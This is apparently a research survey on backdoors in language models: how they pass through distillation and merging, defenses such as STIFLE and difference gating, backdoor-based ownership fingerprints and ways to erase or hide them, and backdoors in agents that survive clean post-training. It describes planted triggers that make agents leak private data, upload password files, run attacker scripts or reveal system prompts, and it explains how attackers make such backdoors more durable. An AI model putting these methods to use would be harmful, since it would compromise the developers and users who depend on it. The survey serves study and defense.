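When the training data includes triggered prompts, a student may learn a backdoor from the data rather than inherit it from the teacher. To tell these apart, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained some students without a teacher. The trigger was a rare two-letter string, and the target response was a fixed refusal. Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The students without a teacher were given human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

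The team also checked how precisely each model had learned the trigger, by replacing it with six other two-letter strings. Selectivity is the refusal rate for the real trigger minus the average rate for the others:

S = A − (C₁ + … + C₆)/6

For example, one group of teachers refused 96% of prompts with the real trigger but also 51% of those with the wrong strings, so their selectivity was 0.45. The table gives the average selectivity in each group.

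| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end of prompt | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, end of prompt | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, end of prompt | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, random position | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random position | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. Replacing the teacher with a trusted one would not have protected them if the attacker could still supply the poisoned answers. The Llama students became much more precise than their teachers, which refused after most two-letter strings. When the trigger was at random positions, the Llama and Gemma students needed the teacher to learn the backdoor.

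The Qwen students needed the teacher even for the easier position, and most of the benefit came from the text of its answers. Students trained on those answers without the teacher's probabilities had a selectivity of 0.40. Their triggered examples were the same as in the data without a teacher, so the improvement must come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a related model is easier for a small student to imitate than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

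A student's backdoor may also work in fewer trigger positions than its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 44% to 89% of prompts that contained it in the middle. Their distilled students refused only 10% to 14% of those prompts, but 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end, where it had been in their training data. Someone who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

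### Bias that the training data itself sets off

If a backdoor's trigger is an ordinary task rather than a special word, the user's own data will set it off. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied biases of this kind in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They added 25 summaries of product reviews, containing advertisements for an invented shop, to the 10,000 examples on which they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 teacher. The teacher then put the advertisement in 69.4% of its review summaries and in no answers to other tasks. A 2-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's text put it in 76.9% of its review summaries and also in no other answers.

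Chaudhari and colleagues call this amplification, but the rates varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, so the increase could be chance. A second attack, which spread 50 advertisements over many tasks, gives better evidence. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%, probably because the student saw far more advertisements in training. The teacher had learned from 50, then put advertisements in about 69% of the answers in the student's 5,000-example training set, or nearly 3,500.

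Giving the student the teacher's probabilities raised these rates by at most 4%. Probabilities matter most when the behavior is almost absent from the text, and here the text showed it openly. The attack uses one language model to write the biased answers and another to criticize them until the bias is hard to notice. A person who read the summaries could have found the advertisements, but filters for improbable text, bias detectors and language models acting as judges all failed to stop the attack reliably.

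### Defenses and their limits

The simplest precaution is to keep triggered prompts out of the data. In Sumit's experiments, this brought selectivity to within 0.004 of zero in every family. But the user doesn't know the trigger, and a T-MTB trigger consists of words nobody would think to remove.

Training the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities stopped Mansurov's refusal backdoors, but it doesn't help when the data contains triggered prompts, and it may not be enough with millions of examples. A student built on a different base model from the teacher's should be safe from subliminal learning. When Dubiński's team tried to pass letter-counting skill from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student, the student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Using a different base model does not protect against T-MTB, whose French backdoor passed from Llama-2 to Mistral and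 worked in 68.6% of triggered tests.

For on-policy distillation, Luo and colleagues limit how strongly a single token can affect the student. With a limit of 1, the score of −2.2 in the earlier example becomes −1. This method, which they call Lazy Defense, doesn't require knowing the trigger. It delayed the backdoor in several tests, but the benefit often shrank as training continued.

Difference Gated Distillation, a method from Fu's team, tries to remove the suspicious signal before the student learns from it. It replaces uncommon words in a prompt with synonyms and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. Wherever they differ by more than a set threshold, the student learns from the version with the synonyms. This lowered the ASR from 89.2% to 15.0% and the FTR from 15.8% to 5.0%. ONION, an older defense that deletes out-of-place words from prompts, left an ASR of 30.8%,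 and fine-mixing, fine-pruning and clean fine-tuning left 41% to 55%. All four older methods also raised the FTR, to between 22% and 32%. Because difference gating targets uncommon words, a trigger made of common ones could go undetected. Setting the threshold too low also harms the student's ordinary performance.

Filtering works badly against subliminal learning because the trait isn't in the meaning of the text. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a student learned nothing directly about the words on a public list of 403 offensive terms. Five of those words still became at least 1,000 times more probable in the student, because related words that were not on the list carried the preference. The test favored this outcome, since it used words whose relatives were mostly missing from the list.

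Tracing the trait to particular training examples is also unreliable. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), removing the traced examples sometimes eliminated much of a student's preference for an animal and sometimes very little. Removing individual tokens where teachers with different traits would diverge usually worked better. But finding those tokens requires teachers with other traits for comparison, and a user who doesn't know what the attacker planted is unlikely to have them.

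Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown trait in the student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write several datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes the same base model on each. The weight changes needed for the tasks should differ from one dataset to the next, while the trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. The method therefore looks for a direction with a large average change relative to its variance:

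u ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary across datasets. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 9, 1 and 5 in a direction related to skill, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in a direction related to the trait. The skill has the larger average, 5 compared with 1. But dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait stands out.

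Strengthening the direction that STIFLE found made a model mention the teacher's favorite animal in answers to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with little effect on task performance. Egan and colleagues tested only such preferences. A backdoor would be harder to recognize, because strengthening its direction might not visibly change the model's answers until someone used the trigger.

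## Backdoors used as ownership marks, and what removes them

The owner of a model can plant a backdoor in it to recognize copies later. If someone offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner sends it the secret trigger and checks for the planted response. A backdoor used this way is a backdoor-based fingerprint, which early papers call a watermark. The owner wants the fingerprint to survive fine-tuning, merging and distillation, which is what a defender fears a malicious backdoor will do.

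### Proving ownership with secret inputs

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave random labels to 100 abstract pictures and trained image classifiers on them along with ordinary data. The models gave all 100 pictures the planted labels, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within half a percentage point of an unmarked model's. Unmarked models matched 7% of the planted labels on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet, about what guessing would give with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

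A dishonest claimant could take someone else's model, note how it labels some odd pictures and pretend to have planted those labels. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues require the owner to publish a cryptographic commitment to the pictures and labels in advance, which hides them from others and stops the owner from changing them. The owner later reveals them to a judge, who tests the suspect model. Once the pictures are public, a thief can train the model to stop giving the planted labels, so the team also outlined a way to prove the match without revealing the pictures.

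The proof depends on how rarely an unrelated model would match by chance. Suppose the owner has ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model matches each one with probability 1 in 100, independently of the others. The probability of at least m matches is

P(m) = Σ_(k ≥ m) C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of ten. This gives 9.6% for at least one match, 0.4% for two, about 1 in 8,800 for three and 1 in 500,000 for four. Three matches are therefore strong evidence against a single suspect. But an owner who screened 10,000 unrelated models on a hub would expect about one of them to reach three matches by chance, and should ask for at least four.

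Adi's fingerprints lasted best when they were part of the training data from the start. Those added to a finished model weakened badly when the team replaced the output layer and retrained the whole network. The team also planted a second fingerprint in a marked model, as a thief might do to claim ownership. After further fine-tuning, the original fingerprint remained, but the second had faded considerably.

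Transferring a marked ImageNet model to CIFAR-10 left 24% of the planted labels intact. That success rate would be fairly weak for a malicious backdoor, but 24 matches in 100 are overwhelming evidence of ownership, because an unrelated model would match about one label in 1,000. However, the owner had to restore the original output layer to run this test, which requires access to the suspect model's weights.

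### Why distillation removed early fingerprints

A thief without access to the weights can send the model ordinary inputs and train a student on its answers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, used a very small network to show why the student loses the fingerprint. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should output 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also trains it to output 1 whenever the second number is −1. A student that sees only ordinary inputs learns to output 1 when this score is positive:

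0.96 max(0, x₁) + 1.08 max(0, x₂) − 1

This is nearly correct for ordinary inputs. When x₂ is −1, the middle term is zero and the score is at most 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, so the student outputs 0. The student therefore loses the fingerprint, even though the neuron that carried it in the original network also took part in the ordinary task.

In larger networks, Jia and colleagues found that fingerprinted inputs mostly activated different neurons from ordinary ones. Their method, entangled watermarking, trains the network to represent both kinds of input similarly:

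L = L_task − κ Σ_l S_l

S_l measures how much fingerprinted inputs overlap with real members of the target class at layer l, and κ sets the weight of S_l. A student that learns to recognize the target class should then respond to the fingerprint too.

Across six combinations of dataset and network, students gave the planted label to an average of 38.4% of inputs with entangled fingerprints, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models. With ordinary fingerprints, the figure was 5.8%. Entanglement lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average and by about three at most. It worked best on simple tasks. Survival was 65.7% for handwritten digits but 18.7% for CIFAR-10, where even the original model gave the planted label only 25.7% of the time. Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner would need fewer than 100 queries for 95% confidence, but this is a low standard for an accusation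 because it allows one false claim in 20.

### Fingerprints for language models

Comparing weights does not reliably show that one language model descends from another. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a fine-tune of Llama 2 whose weights were further from its base model's than those of unrelated models with the same design. They therefore trained models to answer ten secret prompts with the same Japanese word. Each prompt contains a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese names and random tokens, plus an instruction to treat it as a fingerprint. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on these prompts and 50 ordinary instructions took less than a minute.

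Later fine-tuning often damaged fingerprints that were added by training the full model on the simplest prompts. In 10 of 11 models, only 32% to 44% of the prompts still worked. Writing the prompts as a dialogue and training only on the response raised this to 100% in 11 of 12 tests and 75% in the other.

Another version scored 100% on all 11 models, but it tests only the suspect's token embeddings. The owner puts them into the original model with a secret adapter and checks the response there. The test doesn't use the rest of the suspect's network, so the result is little evidence about whether a backdoor would still work after fine-tuning.

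Using the same one-word response for every prompt also weakens the statistical argument. A model that happened to answer garbled text with that word could match all ten prompts, so the owner can't treat the matches as independent. One fine-tuned model answered 36% of strings that only resembled the secret prompts with that word.

### Which fingerprints survive merging

In April 2024, Cong, He and colleagues (*Have You Merged My Model?*) merged a marked Llama-2-7B-chat, which is good at refusing harmful requests, with WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model. They tested Xu's fingerprint and a quantization watermark, which makes a model repeat a fixed sentence at full precision but answer normally when its weights are stored in 8 bits. The table shows how often each mark appeared, in percent, at each merging coefficient of the marked model. The two models' coefficients always added up to 1.

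| Mark and merging method | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, task arithmetic | 0 | 37.5 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Fingerprint, task arithmetic with DARE | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
| Fingerprint, TIES | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fingerprint, TIES with DARE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Watermark, task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.5 |
| Watermark, task arithmetic with DARE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.5 |
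| Watermark, TIES | 0 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Watermark, TIES with DARE | 58.5 | 97 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 100 |

Most of the merged models in the last row did little except repeat the sentence, so that row does not count as a success for the watermark. In every merge that kept at least 70% of both parents' skills, the fingerprint was fully intact and the watermark appeared less than half the time. TIES probably preserved the fingerprint well because it drops small or conflicting changes before averaging, so a large change made by one model may keep almost its full size.

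A thief could remove Xu's fingerprint by using task arithmetic to merge the marked model at a coefficient of 0.2. But the merge also removed most of the marked model's ability to refuse harmful requests, which was the reason to steal it. The merged model solved 48% of the mathematics problems but refused only 14% of harmful requests, compared with 74% for the marked model alone.

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, designed a fingerprint for low coefficients. The owner doesn't know what a thief will merge the model with, so the base model stands in for the unknown partners, as it does in BadMerging. During training, the response must appear in a simulated merge:

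θ_sim = θ_base + 0.1 (θ_owner − θ_base)

Before changing any weights, the method searches for a garbled prompt that already brings the owner's model close to giving the planted response but does not work on the base model. Training then takes only 18 steps and barely affects the model's other abilities.

In merges of three models, a MergePrint fingerprint merged with a coefficient of 0.10 appeared 93% of the time under task arithmetic and always under TIES. It survived equally weighted merges of up to seven models, except that adding a model adapted to Japanese removed it under TIES. The fingerprint remained intact after fine-tuning on Alpaca and after pruning half the weights, but not after pruning 60%. None of seven unmarked models gave the planted response.

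Yamabe and colleagues also found that Xu's fingerprint nearly disappeared at coefficients of 0.5 or less, where it survived much more often in Cong's tests. Yamabe's team marked WizardMath instead of the chat model and required the answer to begin with the planted word, while Cong's team accepted the word anywhere in the answer. *CTCC* (2025) reports that Xu's fingerprint survives task arithmetic better than it survives TIES, the reverse of Cong's finding. Survival rates after fine-tuning also differ, from 34% in Yamabe's test to 100% in *DNF* (2026). Many of these figures come from teams comparing Xu's fingerprint with their own, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

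Results are more consistent for Chain&Hash, which uses unusual but readable questions with random words as answers. In *DNF*, fine-tuning removed it completely, and task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.5 largely removed it. In *CTCC*, it failed even at 0.8. Triggers made of rare strings survived better, which fits Kurita's explanation that ordinary training seldom affects rare trigger words.

Papers on newer designs report very high survival after merging. *KinGuard* (2026) teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of isolated prompts and responses, and its fingerprint's survival rate stayed near 100% at every coefficient tested in merges of Llama-2-7B with WizardMath. The method in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a coded message over many answers and uses error correction, so some answers can be wrong. It succeeded with three model families and four merging methods at a coefficient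 of 0.4. A mark that survives merging may not survive other changes. *ForgetMark* (2026) marks a model by making it unlearn chosen facts. This mark resists merging, but further fine-tuning gradually brings the facts back.

An owner can also plant thousands of fingerprints and accept losing many. According to *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), close to half of 8,192 fingerprints survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. That leaves about 4,000 working prompts, so the owner can reveal a few in each dispute and keep the rest secret.

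### Fingerprints that pass through distillation

Yamabe and colleagues did not expect MergePrint to survive distillation, because ordinary prompts never produce the fingerprint response. Later designs solve this by tying the fingerprint to a whole subject, much as T-MTB uses common words to carry a backdoor into a student model.

The method in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) trains a model to favor certain "green" tokens when it writes about a chosen subject, such as health. A secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens are green at each step. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time and 60% of the tokens in a 200-token answer are green. An unmarked model would reach that share in about one in 400 answers. If the share is still 60% across five such answers, the probability that an unmarked model produced them by chance falls below one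 in a billion. The owner can therefore combine weak evidence from many answers and doesn't need any particular sentence to appear.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a fingerprint tied to school mathematics. Each student trained on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, some to mathematics problems and the rest to general instructions. The fingerprint appeared on none of 100 test questions when the training set had no mathematics answers, on 57 when it had 50, and on 93 when it had 800. The owner needed 22 to claim the model. A thief who wanted the model's mathematical skill would therefore almost certainly copy the fingerprint too.

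This fingerprint was visible in some of the training text. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), a Llama-2 student of a Mistral teacher showed signs of the teacher's fingerprint as it learned more of the teacher's ordinary behavior, even though it had not trained on any of the secret prompts.

Owners who offer only a model's answers can mark the text as the model generates it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) uses a substitute student model to estimate which tokens would leave the most detectable trace in a model trained on them. For the same loss of text quality, this gave stronger detection than earlier watermarks in mathematics, dialogue and programming, even when the real student's architecture was unknown.

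### Removing a fingerprint or hiding it

Ordinary fine-tuning removes fingerprints only as a side effect. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a method to remove them on purpose, using fewer than 1,000 examples. They first train the model on mismatched prompts and responses, which breaks the link between trigger and response, and then on clean data to restore its abilities. This removed several kinds of backdoor-based fingerprint with little loss of performance.

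A thief who sells only access to a model can hide its fingerprints without changing the weights, by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested this against ten fingerprinting methods. Their filters hid every fingerprint from the owner in eight methods and 94% in a ninth, usually reducing the model's performance by a few percent.

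Garbled prompts were the easiest to stop. A small language model measures how improbable each prompt is, and the host refuses the most improbable ones. This blocked all MergePrint fingerprints and almost no real user questions. A model that has memorized a fixed response is abnormally confident when it begins to write it, so the host can block the most likely tokens only at those moments and leave other answers mostly unchanged. Planting the response less firmly would make it harder to detect, but Nasery and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning then erases it more easily.

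*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to suppress a fingerprint during use, by combining several models' predictions and filtering out suspicious tokens.

The subject-based watermark held up best in Nasery's tests. The attack identified some of the green tokens and suppressed them, which hid the watermark in 65% of answers and preserved 92% of the model's performance. The other 35% still passed a test that an unmarked model's answers should pass only 1% of the time. An owner who asked 100 questions would expect 35 positive results instead of one, so the watermark would still identify the model.

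### How far the parallel with attacks holds

MergePrint is direct evidence that a planted response can survive when seven models are averaged, although averaging that many removed the ordinary backdoors in Arora's experiments. An attacker could plant a harmful response in the same way. The attacker could then type in a garbled 174-character trigger, for example to make a content filter approve a forbidden text. But such a trigger would be useless in an attack that depends on ordinary users writing it, such as a hidden advertisement that appears when they ask about a product.

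A fingerprint's survival rate may overstate how well a backdoor would last if it made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. MergePrint plants a single harmless word as the response, which takes very little training, while the harmful backdoor has to work against the model's other training.

An owner also needs much less of a mark to survive than an attacker needs of a backdoor. *EverTracer* (2025) uses a statistical fingerprint. Three kinds of pruning cut the fingerprint's success rate to below 30%, but its AUC, a measure of how well a test separates two groups, stayed above 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker can't use such a faint statistical signal, because each attack has to change what the model does. An attacker who can try many triggers is closer to the owner's position, since one working trigger may be enough.

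Methods that remove or hide fingerprints may not work the same way on malicious backdoors. A host's filter hides a fingerprint without changing the weights, so a user who later obtains the weights also gets the fingerprint. The same would be true of a malicious backdoor. Blocking overconfident tokens could stop a backdoor that inserts a fixed phishing link, but would probably do less against one that produces varied harmful answers. Zhang's team tested its erasure method on fingerprints, so the method's effect on other backdoors is unknown.

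If the method does work on malicious backdoors, people who use it to make downloaded models safer will also erase owners' fingerprints, because they can't tell the two apart without knowing the triggers. An owner who finds no fingerprint therefore can't conclude that the model is unrelated or that someone removed the mark on purpose. The owner may need evidence that doesn't depend on a planted mark, such as the internal refusal patterns compared in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026).

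## Backdoors that outlast a developer's own training

Many developers train an open base model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks by itself. Research up to 2024 found that small classifiers often kept a backdoor through one round of clean fine-tuning, but training an assistant or agent takes longer and usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers or completed tasks. Preference training teaches it to favor the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards its successful attempts at tasks. A developer might expect this much training to remove a backdoor. A backdoor that survives can do more harm in an agent than in a classifier, because an agent can run commands and send data.

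### Agents that kept nearly all of it

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that handle customer requests by calling software tools and agents that operate websites. They poisoned half of the agents' training examples. When the trigger appeared in a tool's output or in hidden text on a web page, the agent sent private information to an outside address.

The team then continued training on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, as a developer who downloaded the agent might. Before this, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on the kinds of task the attacker had poisoned. Even after training on the largest clean dataset, it stayed above 90% for the tool-using agent and close to 100% for the web agent. The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks, so the developer would have noticed only the improvement.

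The attacker poisoned the tool-using agents on retail requests, but the persistence test used airline requests. Before any clean training, the 3-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 54.6% of triggered airline tasks and the 7-billion-parameter agent in 98.1%. The smaller agent's backdoor may therefore have become more reliable as clean training taught the agent to handle airline requests.

Clean training with LoRA on 500 or 1,000 examples left the larger agent's attack success rate at 100%. Only 70 of those examples were airline tasks, and the rest were general function-calling exercises. In a later version of the work, Boisvert and colleagues added reinforcement learning, which left attack success rates above 99%. They point out that outcome-based rewards don't penalize the backdoor, because an agent that leaks the data and then completes the task still earns the full reward.

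They also tried a defense that looks for unusual activity in the directions that fine-tuning changed. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of the harmless tool-use tasks and all the harmless web tasks.

### A trigger that clean data can contain

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input. Once a request reaches a certain number of tokens, the model reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the service's operator. Before further training, the model leaked the whole prompt in up to 100% of tests with inputs just above the threshold.

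The team planted this backdoor with programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that was clean before fine-tuning, so its accuracy on the new task didn't reveal the backdoor. Although all the clean examples had taught it to answer with a topic, it still wrote out the system prompt on many long inputs.

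Unlike a rare-word trigger, a length trigger can easily occur in ordinary data by accident. Some of the news articles were probably long enough, in which case training on them worked directly against the backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested a related situation by mixing clean examples of the triggering length into the poisoned data. Increasing these examples from 20 to 100 lowered the ASR of a backdoor tied to one exact length from 96.9% to 78.1%. The ASR of a backdoor that responded to every length above a threshold fell only from 98.0% to 94.9%. The poisoned examples were still in the data, so purely clean training could have a larger effect.

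### Software agents after two stages of training

Much more of the backdoor disappeared in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of agents that repair software. The researchers planted a backdoor in three Qwen models. A particular comment in the code made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers then acted as the developer, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 successful repairs and then applying reinforcement learning on 1,600 other tasks.

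Every model had an ASR of 100% at release. The table gives the ASR, in percent, after each stage. The last two columns show backdoors that the attacker deliberately made more durable before release.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Durable, after fine-tuning | Durable, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
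| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly affected what was left. The test had only 100 triggered prompts per model, so changes of one or two points could be chance. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues can't explain this increase and don't know whether it would recur.

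An ASR of 7% is still useful to an attacker who can put the trigger in many files. If an agent encounters the trigger ten times and each attempt succeeds independently, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

The attacker in these experiments had no access to the developer's data or tasks. In an earlier version, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, the ordinary backdoors still had attack success rates of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest model after fine-tuning. Zhao's team had likewise found that backdoors in LLaMA survived better when the attacker and victim used the same dataset.

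The results for the largest model are less realistic. Planting the backdoor cut the share of problems the model solved on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared the backdoored model with the original would probably not have used it.

### Poison that enters before the base model exists

A base model can also acquire a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text, without anyone altering its weights. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model to act as a command-line agent, using only clean data. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing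 a certain company's name.

The next table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model as training progresses. It gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded and the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, both averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
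|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, single attempt | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| File path, any of 32 | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Rare string, any of 32 | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The backdoor was mostly inactive after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format, which made the backdoor usable. Preference training then barely changed the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it modestly at most. For example, the rate for the file-path trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 56.0% to 51.9%, counting a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

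Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the attack look much stronger. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The measure suits an attacker who gets many opportunities, but it isn't comparable with the single-attempt rates in most other studies.

The file-path trigger may have done better than the rare string partly because it was tested on requests to set up software, where downloading a script is a natural response, while the rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks. But the requests alone do not explain the attack's success, since models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command.

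The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented it. Some stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, and others showed an assistant acting on it in a conversation. The table covers the prose documents. The poisoned conversations produced an average ASR of at most about 4% over 32 attempts at any stage. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a learned way of responding but doesn't contradict a false belief about what a situation requires. They did not test this explanation separately.

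Backdoors also survived clean training better in larger models. After all the clean training, the file-path trigger worked within 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. These results cover only models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Why the figures differ so much

The table sets the four studies side by side, using single-attempt rates for Hu's file-path trigger. All figures are ASRs in percent.

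| Study | Model | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | Tool-using and web agents | 100 | Above 90 | Above 99 |
| Wen and colleagues | Chat model retrained to sort news | Up to 100 | About 40 | – |
| Zhan and colleagues | Software agent, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Hu and colleagues | Command-line agent, 4 billion | 3.8 | 48.7 | 50.9 |

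These numbers can't be used to rank the attacks because the teams trained under different conditions. Boisvert's team continued training its tool-using agent at a learning rate of 0.000001, while Zhan's team used a rate 50 times higher, which lets each step change the weights much more. Zhan's clean examples also closely resembled the situations in which the trigger would appear, whereas much of the clean data in Boisvert's LoRA test came from other kinds of task.

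The studies also measure success differently. Boisvert's team ran a complete task and checked whether the agent took the harmful action, while Zhan's team stopped the agent at one point and examined its next command. Hu's model had no working agent backdoor before supervised fine-tuning, so the rise in its success rate can't be used to measure how much of the association fine-tuning erased.

### When clean training erodes a backdoor

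Clean data without the trigger give a model no direct reason to drop a backdoor, but they can still affect it by changing weights that it shares with ordinary behavior. As Kurita's team had worked out for classifiers, a clean training step weakens the backdoor when the two gradients conflict. From the same approximation, Zhan and colleagues derive two things that should help a backdoor last, its initial strength S and its compatibility C with clean training:

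S = −ln L_bd

C = G_bd · G_cl / ‖G_bd‖

G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss L_bd, G_cl is the gradient of the developer's clean loss, and C is the component of G_cl along G_bd. Suppose G_bd is (3, 4). If G_cl is (1, −2), then C is (3 − 8)/5 = −1, and a training step on the clean loss weakens the backdoor. If G_cl is (2, −1), then C is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4, and the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the developer's data contain no trigger.

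A backdoor's attack success rate at release is a poor measure of its strength. The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.998% for the attacker's command. The durable version had a strength of 14.3, or about 99.99994%. Both would succeed every time in an ordinary test, but the durable version can lose much more strength before it fails.

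To test the effects of strength and compatibility, the team made many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned them all the same way. Among variants with compatibility near zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. At similar strength, backdoors with greater compatibility generally survived better. The team could hold each factor only roughly constant, and it measured compatibility on the developer's own data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. But the durable backdoors in the earlier table came from an attacker who used separate data to increase both factors before release, so an attacker can improve persistence in advance.

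Reinforcement learning does even less to remove a backdoor that stays inactive. It adjusts the model according to what the model does during training. If no task contains the trigger, the model almost never issues the attacker's command, so it rarely loses reward for it. In Zhan's experiments, this stage also used a learning rate at most one hundredth of that in supervised fine-tuning, so the backdoor may have survived partly because the weights changed so little.

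Clean training works much better against a backdoor when the clean examples activate it. Two of Zhan's experimental variants misfired on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger, so ordinary examples constantly exposed the harmful behavior. The attack success rate of both variants fell to zero within the first pass through the clean data. Their compatibility was also negative, so the misfires may not be the only cause.

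Training on new data can also help. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same successful repairs, the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Shen's team had seen a similar leveling off when it repeatedly trained BERT on the same reviews. When Zhan's team switched to 4,871 examples that the model had not seen, the ASR fell from 17% to 2% over 3,100 steps. However, the new examples were all unsuccessful repair attempts, and the team did not establish whether the agent could still do its job as well afterward.

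## How far a compromised model spreads on model hubs

A backdoor that survives a developer's training can pass to any model others build from the result. The number of models at risk depends on how many are derived from the compromised model and by what methods.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). It had 3,273,389 on November 26, 2026, when Düzgün scanned the whole site (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

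Some uploaders name the model they started from, so researchers can join these records into family trees. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this with data on 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. In their data, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own.

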